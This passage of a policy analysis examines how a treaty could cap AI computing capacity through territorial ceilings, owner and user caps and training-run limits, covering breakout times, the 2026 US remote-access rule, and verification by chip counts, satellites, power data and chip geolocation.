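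In mid-September, more than six months after the attack, an Amazon facility in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Amazon had restored only five services at each, while more than 130 in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted. Water used to put out the fires had added to the damage. Some customers lost data permanently, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026).

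Iran also claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's later account of the damage mentions the drones but not this missile strike, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

These were ordinary cloud facilities, and no comparable attack on a large AI training site is publicly known. AI sites tend to be much larger, so they would probably be easier to hit. Losing one would also cost more, since each gigawatt of AI capacity costs $50 billion or more, according to The Wall Street Journal.

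The attack also shows why military work in a commercial data centre is a risk for its other customers. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had chosen the Bahrain site because Amazon ran US military computing there. Amazon declined to comment. The banks and delivery firms that used Amazon's Gulf sites had no control over which other customers shared them.

A treaty with ceilings on every country would make recovery from an attack harder. Amazon told its customers to move to other regions, and the UAE relaxed its strict data rules so that some organisations could go abroad. Those regions needed spare capacity. Suppose five countries each have a ceiling of 200,000 H100-equivalents, all have reached it, and an attack destroys everything in one of them. To replace the loss, the other four would each have to install 50,000 more, exceeding their ceilings by 25 per cent. The treaty could allow this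 for a limited period, as the Adapted CFE Treaty allowed temporary deployments above a host's ceiling. The difficulty would be removing the extra chips once the damaged site reopened.

### How long a breakout would take

Ceilings could give the other parties time to react if a government seized chips or broke the agreement with its own. Breakout time, the time needed to complete a prohibited run, is:

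breakout time = FLOP ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of full speed that the chips reach on average, 40 per cent in the earlier examples. With 100,000 H100-equivalents and the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the result is:

10²⁴ ÷ (100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 25,300 seconds, or about 7 hours.

The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of capacity. It also includes limits of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule, and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

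| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 293 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 146 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 15 days |

Scher and colleagues give shorter times, for example two years instead of five for 16 chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit calculations, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Together, these assumptions make the run 2.5 times as fast. They describe their assumptions as realistic but optimistic, so a party might well need longer.

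The shortest times in the table are theoretical. Each training step depends on the one before, so adding chips cannot shorten a run indefinitely. The table counts only computing time, but a party could write the software and collect the data while still complying, then start the run on the day it broke the agreement.

### The ceiling needed for a chosen breakout time

Turning the formula round gives the largest ceiling that would keep the breakout time above a chosen minimum:

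ceiling = FLOP ÷ (time × operations per second per chip × utilisation).

| Minimum breakout time | Ceiling for 10²⁴ FLOP | Ceiling for 10²⁶ FLOP | Ceiling for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 980 | 98,000 | 490,000 |
| 90 days | 330 | 33,000 | 160,000 |
| 1 year | 80 | 8,000 | 40,000 |

If the treaty banned runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and the parties wanted 90 days' warning, each country could have only 330 H100-equivalents, or about 40 servers with eight chips each. That would shut down almost all AI services, including the harmless ones that Scher and colleagues want to preserve. With a limit as low as theirs, a country ceiling cannot provide useful warning, and the parties have to rely on monitors to stop a prohibited run within hours.

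With a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the 90-day ceiling would be about 160,000 H100-equivalents. This is more than three times what the Diffusion Rule allowed a middle-tier country under ordinary licences, so many governments could probably accept it. China and the United States would have to give up most of their capacity to comply. The Institute for Progress estimates the capacity inside China in 2026 at 3.6 million H100-equivalents, which could complete a run of that size in about four days.

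Even a workable ceiling would lose its effect as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. To keep 90 days' warning of a model as capable as one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, the parties would have to lower the ceiling from about 160,000 to 54,000 after one year and to 18,000 after two. The draft agreement would ban research into more efficient training, partly to stop this decline. Without such a ban, governments would have to keep renegotiating the ceilings downwards.

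These figures also hold only if a party uses just the chips on its own territory. Rented capacity or linked sites in other countries would shorten the breakout time.

### Stopping a run in time

Consolidating chips at fewer sites can shorten the time other parties need to notice a breakout and respond, but it does not slow down the chips. If inspectors discovered a prohibited run at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and the parties cut its power two days after the run began, the chips could already have completed almost 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about seven times the draft's limit.

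Scher and colleagues therefore try to keep such a run from starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written approval before any run above 10²² FLOP could start. If monitors could not establish what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

The parties could also restrict the network inside the building. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links within each group. Connections out of each group would be fast enough to answer users' requests in text but too slow for ordinary large-scale training. One group working alone would need 229 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 7 hours for the whole site of 100,000 chips. A government that wanted to break out would first have to rewire the building in front of the inspectors. This seems a more practical way to gain time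 than a ceiling of 330 chips, although training methods that need less communication between groups would weaken it.

Some people who share the researchers' fears object that the draft leaves too many chips in existence. If governments destroyed the chips and closed the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity for a breakout. Scher and colleagues accept that this would be safer in that respect, but their draft keeps the chips because existing AI systems are useful. They are optimistic that strong monitoring and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough. As a compromise, the draft would let the governing council limit annual chip production, so that no party could build up a large surplus before withdrawing.

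### Sites, countries and controlling parties

Capacity can be concentrated in a few buildings, in a few countries, or under the control of a few governments or companies. The number of buildings largely determines how much work inspectors have and how much a single strike can destroy, while the number of countries determines how much one host government can seize.

The table compares four ways to divide one million H100-equivalents, with equal amounts at each site.

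| Design | Sites | Lost in one strike | Available to one host | Host's time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few sites in one country | 5 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 15 days |
| Many sites in one country | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 15 days |
| Few sites in five countries | 5 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 73 days |
| Many sites in ten countries | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 146 days |

If the five sites are in five countries instead of one, inspectors have the same number of buildings to check, but each host can seize only a fifth as much. Dividing the chips among 100 sites in one country protects them well against missiles and local power failures, but not against the host government. Sites on the same grid could also still lose power together.

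Scher and Thiergart favour concentrating capacity in few countries, and in few places within each, because an agreement needs the cooperation of every government with enough capacity to break it. Having five hosts instead of one also means that five governments might seize chips or expel inspectors. Each could do less damage than a single host could, but it is more likely that at least one would try.

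The benefit also depends on the size of the prohibited run. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a host with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of that size in 7 hours, and a single site with 10,000 could finish it in three days. Dividing capacity among ten countries would then do little to prevent a breakout, but it would still keep one country from using control over the rest of the world's AI services as leverage.

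### Who controls consolidated chips

One company could own all five sites in five countries, and its home government might be able to compel it to use them together. An agreement can also concentrate control. In the 2025 draft, the governing council initially consists of the United States and China, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. The draft's list of possible monitoring methods includes a way for the council to disable chips remotely.

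The council can act on its own initiative only if its members agree, so China could probably block an order to disable Chinese chips, and the United States could probably block one to disable American chips. Malaysia or the UAE would have no such protection. Consolidation under these rules would give the two strongest powers a lot of control over everyone else's computing capacity and much less over each other's.

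An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, has almost the same article on consolidation but divides authority differently. Its council has 15 members, five of them the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected to represent different regions. Each member has one vote, most decisions need a simple majority and nobody has a veto. The draft does not list remote deactivation among the monitoring methods. The two versions show that governments could put chips in a few places without giving control of them to only a few countries. But the United States and China might not accept being outvoted on the use of their own data centres, and the later version is probably more realistic about that.

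Scher and colleagues concede that a government could use centralised AI infrastructure for authoritarian purposes, but argue that having no agreement would be worse, because a private company might then develop superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They also suggest safeguards such as multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency. Their argument is a reasonable defence of having an agreement, if one shares their expectations about superintelligence, but a weaker defence of the two-member council, since an agreement with a broader council would prevent the same outcome.

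### Combining consolidation and dispersal

A mixed design would divide chips among several countries and concentrate each country's share at a few sites. The country ceiling would limit how many chips one host government could seize. A separate limit on each site would reduce the loss from an attack, and a maximum number of sites would keep inspection manageable.

Suppose each of five countries has a ceiling of 200,000 H100-equivalents and may use up to four sites, none with more than 50,000. Inspectors would then have 20 buildings to monitor, compared with five if each country used a single site. One strike could destroy at most 5 per cent of world capacity instead of 20 per cent, though one host could still seize up to 20 per cent.

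The sites would need to be far enough apart that one attack or grid failure was unlikely to disable several of them. Amazon's zones are less than 100 kilometres apart, and in the UAE they did not meet that standard. A large country could require several hundred kilometres between sites, but Bahrain, Singapore and Luxembourg are too small for that. They could have a single site with a lower ceiling, or share an allowance with other countries in the region. Neither option would be popular with governments that have already built more capacity than it would allow.

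Countries without a site could still rent the chips remotely. Scher and Thiergart see no conflict between this and consolidation, because inspection depends on where the chips are rather than who owns or uses them. But a tenant can lose access, so a government that gave up its own data centres under the treaty would want more than a commercial contract in return. It might ask for a guaranteed amount of computing time at sites in at least two countries, so that no single host could cut it off completely.

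## Caps on owners and users

An owner cap limits the AI computing capacity that a company or state may own, and a user cap limits the capacity it may use, including any it rents. Unlike a territorial ceiling, both apply to chips anywhere in the world.

### One stock of chips, three counts

Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents. Country A hosts 6 million, B 3 million and C 1 million. Companies from A own all the capacity in A and C, and companies from B own all the capacity in B. Companies from B rent half of the capacity in C, and users from C rent the other half.

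| Millions of H100-equivalents | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located in the country | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Owned by its companies | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Used by its companies | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Each row adds up to 10 million. If a treaty gave B a territorial ceiling of 3 million and an owner cap of 3 million, B would comply with both while using 3.5 million. Only a user cap of 3 million would prohibit the extra half million.

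Country C has the opposite problem. Its companies own no computing capacity and use 500,000 H100-equivalents, so C would comply with an owner cap of zero or a user cap of 500,000. But its government could seize the million H100-equivalents located there, and only a territorial ceiling counts all of them against C.

Another weakness of an owner cap is that an owner can comply by selling chips and renting them back. If A's companies had a cap of 6 million, they could sell their million chips in C to an investment fund there and lease them back for five years, without moving any or switching any off. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent almost all of their computing capacity, so an owner cap would hardly restrict them directly, though it would restrict the cloud companies that supply them. Owner caps make more sense as a limit on how much capacity one government could command through its companies.

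Negotiators would also have to choose between capping companies and capping states. If each company were limited to 1 million, seven companies could own A's 7 million, and an eighth could add another million. A cap on the state would apply to the combined holdings of all its companies, and its government would have to divide the allowance among them, much as the members of each CFE group divided theirs.

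A treaty that caps users would need to define use. A customer that reserves 100,000 chips and runs 60,000 can start the other 40,000 at any moment, so it is safer to count reserved chips than running ones. When a hospital sends a question to a chatbot, the chips would presumably count against the developer that runs the model, because otherwise almost everyone with a phone would be a user.

### The American rule on remote access

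No government has a complete user cap. The closest is a US regulation, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said when announcing it that it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions on American technology.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100-equivalents) to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

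The threshold of 760 H100-equivalents is low. In 90 days at 40 per cent of full speed, that much hardware could complete a training run of about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. According to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the American law firm WilmerHale, the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that capacity as a small order, without a licence.

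It matters whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them together. If ten Chinese customers each rent 100 H100-equivalents from a data centre, their combined 1,000 is over the threshold, but none of them is over it alone. WilmerHale writes that the bureau counts the access that the restricted "companies" receive, and Morrison Foerster also uses the plural. But National Law Review refers to access for "a company", and Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) refers to "an entity". The regulation's phrase "aggregate TPP" doesn't settle the question, because it means the sum of the chips' performance and doesn't specify whether to add customers together.

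A combined count is the more likely reading, and the safer one for a data centre to assume. It would also be harder to evade, since a company could not stay under the threshold by splitting its rental among subsidiaries at the same site. The bureau could clarify this when it responds to public comments.

On either reading, the rule does not cap a company's total use, because it counts only what restricted companies use at one data centre or at several linked ones. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100-equivalents at each of 20 unconnected data centres, for a total of 14,000, if it was the only restricted customer at each. Evasion on a very large scale would be difficult, though, because Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 separate data centres to rent the million or so H100-equivalents that analysts think they use abroad.

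The bureau could also license a rental much larger than 12 million TPP because, according to National Law Review, it will consider applications case by case.

### Chips already abroad

A data centre might import chips for a Japanese customer and rent them to a Chinese company two years later. The chips stay in the same racks, but the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which requires authorisation. Whoever has the chips must obtain it, even a company that had no part in importing them. Exporters have to tell buyers about this requirement in advance.

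The rule also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers. US export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but suppliers cannot use that exemption here if they know about a restricted use.

Data centres that already provided a "significant" volume of computing to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions. The rule does not define "significant", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that anything above 12 million TPP probably qualifies. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which prohibition an existing data centre would break by continuing without a licence. The main threat therefore seems to be the loss of future chips, which should worry operators more if they plan to expand than if their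 buildings are full.

One exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content. Online shops and social media companies use them, so Alibaba and ByteDance could benefit. The computing must be used only for this purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify.

Like any exemption for civilian chips, this one is easy to abuse, and even honest use would free up chips in China for training.

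### Knowing the customer

The rule relies on companies to find out who is using the chips. An exporter must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. American officials can then put pressure on the company that sells the chips instead of investigating every tenant in Johor themselves.

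Lawyers differ on the consequences of an incomplete answer. According to WilmerHale and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), if a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the bureau will presume that the exporter knew about the prohibited use. National Law Review and A&O Shearman describe the missing information as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. On either interpretation, a data centre that refuses to identify its customers will probably have trouble buying advanced American chips.

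### Limits by place in the same rule

Besides controlling users, the rule's drafters required licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever would use them, because they saw a higher risk of diversion there. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting other officials.

| | Data centre control | Five-country control |
|---|---|---|
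| Where it applies | every foreign country | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| What triggers it | large-scale use by restricted companies | delivery of advanced chips |
| Data centres of US-headquartered companies | covered | exempt if the supplier reports monthly |

The exemption in the last row requires the recipient or its ultimate parent to have its headquarters in the United States. The supplier's monthly reports must name the parties and their ultimate parents and give the type, number and performance of the chips. An American cloud company can therefore receive chips in Malaysia without a licence under the five-country control, but it still needs a licence under the data centre control to rent a large number of them to Chinese customers.

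The five countries have no quotas, unlike middle-tier countries under the rescinded Diffusion Rule. Officials will judge each application partly by how well the host country enforces its export controls and cooperates with the bureau. A host could in principle receive any number of chips if the US government trusted it and the buyers. The rule also gives hosts a reason to police their own data centres. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or additions to the Entity List. Foreign organisations on this US list need special permission to receive American goods.

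The United Arab Emirates has separate terms. According to Holland & Knight, transactions need a licence unless they involve only preapproved organisations. A&O Shearman link this to another US rule, from July 2026, that gives the country favourable treatment, and say officials will normally approve licences for the country.

The rules for exports to China also still include limits by place. A licensing policy from January 2026, published in the Federal Register, allows some chips to go to China but caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped for use in the United States. If American customers receive 400,000 chips of one type, for example, China and Macau can receive at most 200,000. The ratio limits new shipments, not the total installed, so China's stock could keep growing every year. The policy also requires the buyer to screen its remote users.

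It makes sense to keep country and regional ceilings alongside caps on owners and users, because checks on users work only if the data centre's operator still has the chips and is honest about its customers. If someone smuggles the chips to another country, no operator is left to check the customers, so officials have to be more careful about where they let chips go in the first place.

### The argument over legal authority

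For years, the bureau had told companies that renting out computing capacity was not an export. Wiley traces this position to an advisory opinion from January 2009, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. The bureau reasoned that the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology.

The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly extend export controls to remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale infers that the bureau thought it needed new powers from Congress, and considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

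The drafters tried to avoid this difficulty by attaching the licence to the chips instead of the rental service. This is fairly persuasive for new shipments, because American officials already restrict exports according to how the buyer will use the goods. In a passage of the rule quoted by The Vanguard USA, the drafters call it "a logical extension of existing controls". It is harder to call a rental contract a "transfer" when the chips have neither moved nor changed owner. A foreign company that bought its chips lawfully before the rule existed would have the best grounds to object.

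The bureau also claims that some past rentals were already illegal under an older rule, which it says covered exports made on behalf of a Chinese company, including cases in which that company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. It advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these claims about past projects contestable. The claims could affect the Johor operator that gets most of its revenue from one technology company, if that customer is Chinese and also uses most of the computing capacity.

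The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. The law firm WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS still has to issue the licences and enforce the rule, so its lack of enthusiasm could matter as much as a court challenge.

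A treaty would largely avoid the question of authority, because each party could pass a law giving its regulators power over rentals. The American dispute suggests that governments would need to pass those laws before a user cap took effect, since existing export law may not be enough.

### First reactions

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised measures to protect the country's interests, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The complaint about jurisdiction has some substance, because the United States is deciding which customers a Malaysian company may serve from a building in Malaysia. Its justification is that the chips contain or depend on American technology.

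In the week before the rule, during the controversy over Megaspeed's suspected diversion of Nvidia chips, Malaysia's trade ministry said that the country welcomed data centres but would not let anyone use it to get around export controls. The minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Singapore confirmed the same week that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers sent through its territory to Malaysia. Both governments had a clear interest in showing Washington that they could supervise the chips they hosted, though neither was commenting on user caps.

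Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The article also cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity abroad before the rule arrived. Any contracts they signed may not help much, because the rule also covers existing rentals. The chip sellers' warnings to smaller cloud companies are early evidence that a user control can change companies' behaviour, but they don't show how many Chinese customers have lost access or found another provider.

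### Which country a company belongs to

Both caps require officials to decide which country a company belongs to. The American rule uses two tests, the location of the company's headquarters and the location of its ultimate parent, and either can make the company restricted. The rule therefore covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company, as well as a company headquartered in Shanghai with an American parent.

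These tests work for a list of restricted countries, but they would cause double counting in a treaty that gave every country a cap. The Shanghai company's capacity would count toward both the Chinese and US caps. Negotiators would have to choose one test, and the ultimate parent test is probably better because the ultimate parent usually makes the final decisions.

A company's ultimate parent could also move its headquarters from B to C. All the company's computing capacity would then count against C instead of B, even if its engineers, customers and data centres stayed where they were. Moving a head office is much easier than moving a data centre. A treaty could keep counting the company against its former country for several years, or consider where its owners and managers live.

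A shell company can hide its real owner. If the register shows a law office in a third country as the owner, a provider may have no way to find the real one. The American rule therefore covers indirect ownership, and Holland & Knight think it also requires companies to consider control. Control is a more useful test than ownership but harder to apply, because a lender or a dominant customer may be able to direct a company without holding any shares.

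How a cap applies to a joint venture depends heavily on the counting method. For example, a company from country A might own 60 per cent of a venture with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a company from country B the other 40 per cent.

| Counting method | Counts against A | Counts against B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority owner only | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| In proportion to shares | 60,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
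| Every owner with at least 25 per cent | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

If computing capacity counts only against the majority owner's cap, the company from B could take 49 per cent of ten such ventures and still have a count of zero, even if its contracts entitled it to half of their computing, or 500,000 H100-equivalents.

Counting in proportion to shares avoids this but can understate control. For example, if a company owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 60 per cent of a data centre, its share is 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6), although it can probably control the whole data centre. The third method covers both cases, but it counts some chips twice and would penalise a pension fund that held a 25 per cent stake purely as an investment. For a user cap, the contract setting out who may use the computing is a better guide than the shares.

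State influence is a bigger problem if the caps apply to companies. A government that could direct ten companies, each with a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, could control a million. It could direct them through laws, loans or public contracts without owning them. The line between public and private companies can be unclear, as with G42, which the UAE's national security adviser controls. A cap on each state avoids the need to draw that line, but it would not help if a government had influence over a company whose ultimate parent was in another country.

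### Resale and tenants of tenants

A tenant may rent out its capacity to someone else. Suppose a cloud provider rents 50,000 H100-equivalents to a software company, which keeps 20,000 and rents 30,000 to an AI developer. If the treaty counted everyone in the chain as a user, the provider would have 50,000, the software company 50,000 and the developer 30,000, which adds up to 130,000. To get the correct total of 50,000, the treaty would have to count capacity only for the last tenant to rent it. But the provider has a contract only with the software company and may not know about the developer.

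The treaty could make each tenant report its own customers, or count the full 50,000 against the software company's cap until it identified the developer. The second approach would give the company a strong reason to identify the developer.

A company can also benefit from computing without renting any, by paying a developer in another country to train a model and hand over the weights. To address this, the preamble to the US rule extends the licence requirement to customers from unrestricted countries that train models for a restricted company, take part in that training, or provide the company with models, according to Holland & Knight's summary.

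The last of these conditions is very broad. A Japanese developer that sold access to its model to one Chinese company could be covered, even if its other thousand customers were all Japanese. A treaty with a similar clause would have to specify how much of the developer's capacity to count against China. Counting all of it would make the figures almost meaningless, but counting a thousandth would be too little if the Chinese company had commissioned the model. A more reasonable rule would count the computing used for training against whoever ordered the model, and the computing used for ordinary sales of access against the developer.

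User caps cannot limit who obtains a published model. If a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, a company in a capped country can obtain the result of a large training run without using any of its allowance, though it still needs chips to run the model.

### Limits on the size of a training run

A limit on the size of a training run avoids most of these problems because it applies regardless of where the chips are or who owns them. The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A larger run would break the ban whether the developer owned or rented the chips, and whether it used one site or eight. In the three-country example, it would not matter that companies from B used chips in C.

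Such a limit requires a careful definition of a run. A developer could stop at 9 × 10²³ FLOP, save the weights and start a "new" run from them. Five such runs would total 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times the limit, although each would be legal on its own. The treaty would therefore have to count all the computing that went into a model, including its earlier versions. It would also need a rule for computing spent on a different model that generated the training data.

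Unlike a cap on capacity, a limit on runs lets hospitals, banks and other users run existing models on as many chips as they like. But it also leaves the chips available for a breakout. With 3.5 million H100-equivalents at 40 per cent of full speed, companies from B could complete a prohibited run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days. The limit also does not restrict how many permitted runs they complete. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the world's 10 million H100-equivalents could in theory finish a maximum-size run every seven hours.

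The parties could combine a limit on training runs, which would define what is prohibited, with a cap on capacity, which would lengthen the breakout time. Unlike a territorial ceiling of the same size, a user cap at the earlier figure of 160,000 H100-equivalents would give 90 days' warning of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP even if the party rented chips abroad.

But a government that has decided to break a treaty may also seize chips that do not count towards its user cap. Country C's companies use 500,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. If C's government took over all the chips on its territory and could keep them running, the same run would take 15 days.

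## Checking compliance by place and by owner

To check a territorial ceiling, inspectors need to know how many chips of each type are inside one country. To check an owner cap, they need to know who owns chips worldwide, and to check a user cap, who has the right to run them.

The evidence needed to check limits on one set of machines may be in several places. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Singapore's Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre belonging to YTL, a Malaysian company. An inspector in the building could count the chips towards a Malaysian ceiling. Checking an owner cap would require the purchase records, which might be in Singapore, and checking a user cap would require the contract with Alibaba.

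All three counts will be too low if there are chips that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the hardest problem. They think governments could monitor known chips and track new ones even in small facilities, but that smaller hidden sites are harder to find, and the smallest almost impossible.

### Counting declared chips

An agreement would probably start with each government declaring its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would then check the declarations against the buildings. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments gave inspectors access. The inspectors would count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stayed in place.

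Inspectors would not have to check every chip. Suppose a government declares 50,000 chips at a site but has secretly removed 1 per cent of them. If inspectors look for 300 serial numbers chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

A sample of declared chips does not reveal extra ones, though, so inspectors would also need to see every room that could hold them.

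Factory records provide a second check. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Governments could therefore register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. If the register listed 500,000 chips delivered to a country and inspectors found 420,000, that country's government would have to explain the other 80,000. The register would need to include Chinese factories, and it would not cover chips sold before it began.

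### Searching for undeclared sites

Satellites are the main way to look for hidden data centres without the host's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. This difference in detectability is mostly due to the cooling equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment |
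|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

The threshold rests on one open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software identified every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But the result assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone were, the two writers would not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

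The detection threshold is also in megawatts, but a treaty would probably limit computing capacity. If new chips did twice as much computing per watt, a site just too small to detect would hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

How much a missed site matters depends on the treaty. By the earlier breakout estimates, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 293 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would give informants and intelligence agencies some time to discover it. The same site would need only three days for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

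Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres if the utility cooperates. Data centres use a large, steady amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and Bitcoin mines also run continuously, and the United States alone has at least 137 large Bitcoin mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to investigate individually. But a 0.1-megawatt data centre is one of millions of customers with similar demand. A site with its own gas turbines may not appear in the grid's records.

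### Malaysia's disclosure duty

Malaysia plans to require disclosure of chip imports and power use, which would provide some of the information needed for a territorial ceiling. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that companies planning data centres would also have to name the operators and locations, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) adds that 55 of the country's 117 approved data centre projects were already operating.

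The duty is not yet law. The government expects to introduce a data centre bill in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Johari has since said that operators will have to declare only chips subject to US export controls. That makes sense for a government trying to reassure Washington, but a count of Malaysia's capacity based on those declarations would miss any Chinese-made chips outside the controls.

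Import figures also have to be adjusted for chips that leave. Johari said some tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. If a site imports 100,000 chips and its tenants send 20,000 abroad, only 80,000 should count towards a Malaysian ceiling. Malaysia has had additional rules on exports of advanced American chips since July 2026, which could provide the number of chips re-exported if companies comply.

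Officials hope that power data will show when declared imports don't match a site's operations. According to Tom's Hardware, cited by The Vanguard USA, it is virtually impossible to work out the number of chips from power use alone. For example, a site drawing 14 megawatts could be running 10,000 H100s at a full load of 1.4 kilowatts each, or about 14,300 averaging 70 per cent of that power. Idle chips would be even harder to detect. Power data can still rule out some claims, since a site drawing 14 megawatts could not be running 50,000 H100s at full load.

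The planned law would be less useful for checking compliance with a user cap. In late November the ministry still had no details from operators about their customers in China. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times said that confidentiality agreements bind most operators, and that a company renting out only space and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

### Chips that report their location

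A chip can help establish where it is by answering signals from servers at known places. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × response time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

A chip that responds to a server within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the response to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Measuring the delay to several servers narrows down where the chip is.

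The method depends on a secret key inside each chip to prove that the right chip is answering. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, for example by having another machine near the server answer instead. A chip that is switched off or disconnected gives no answer, and inspectors then have to find out why.

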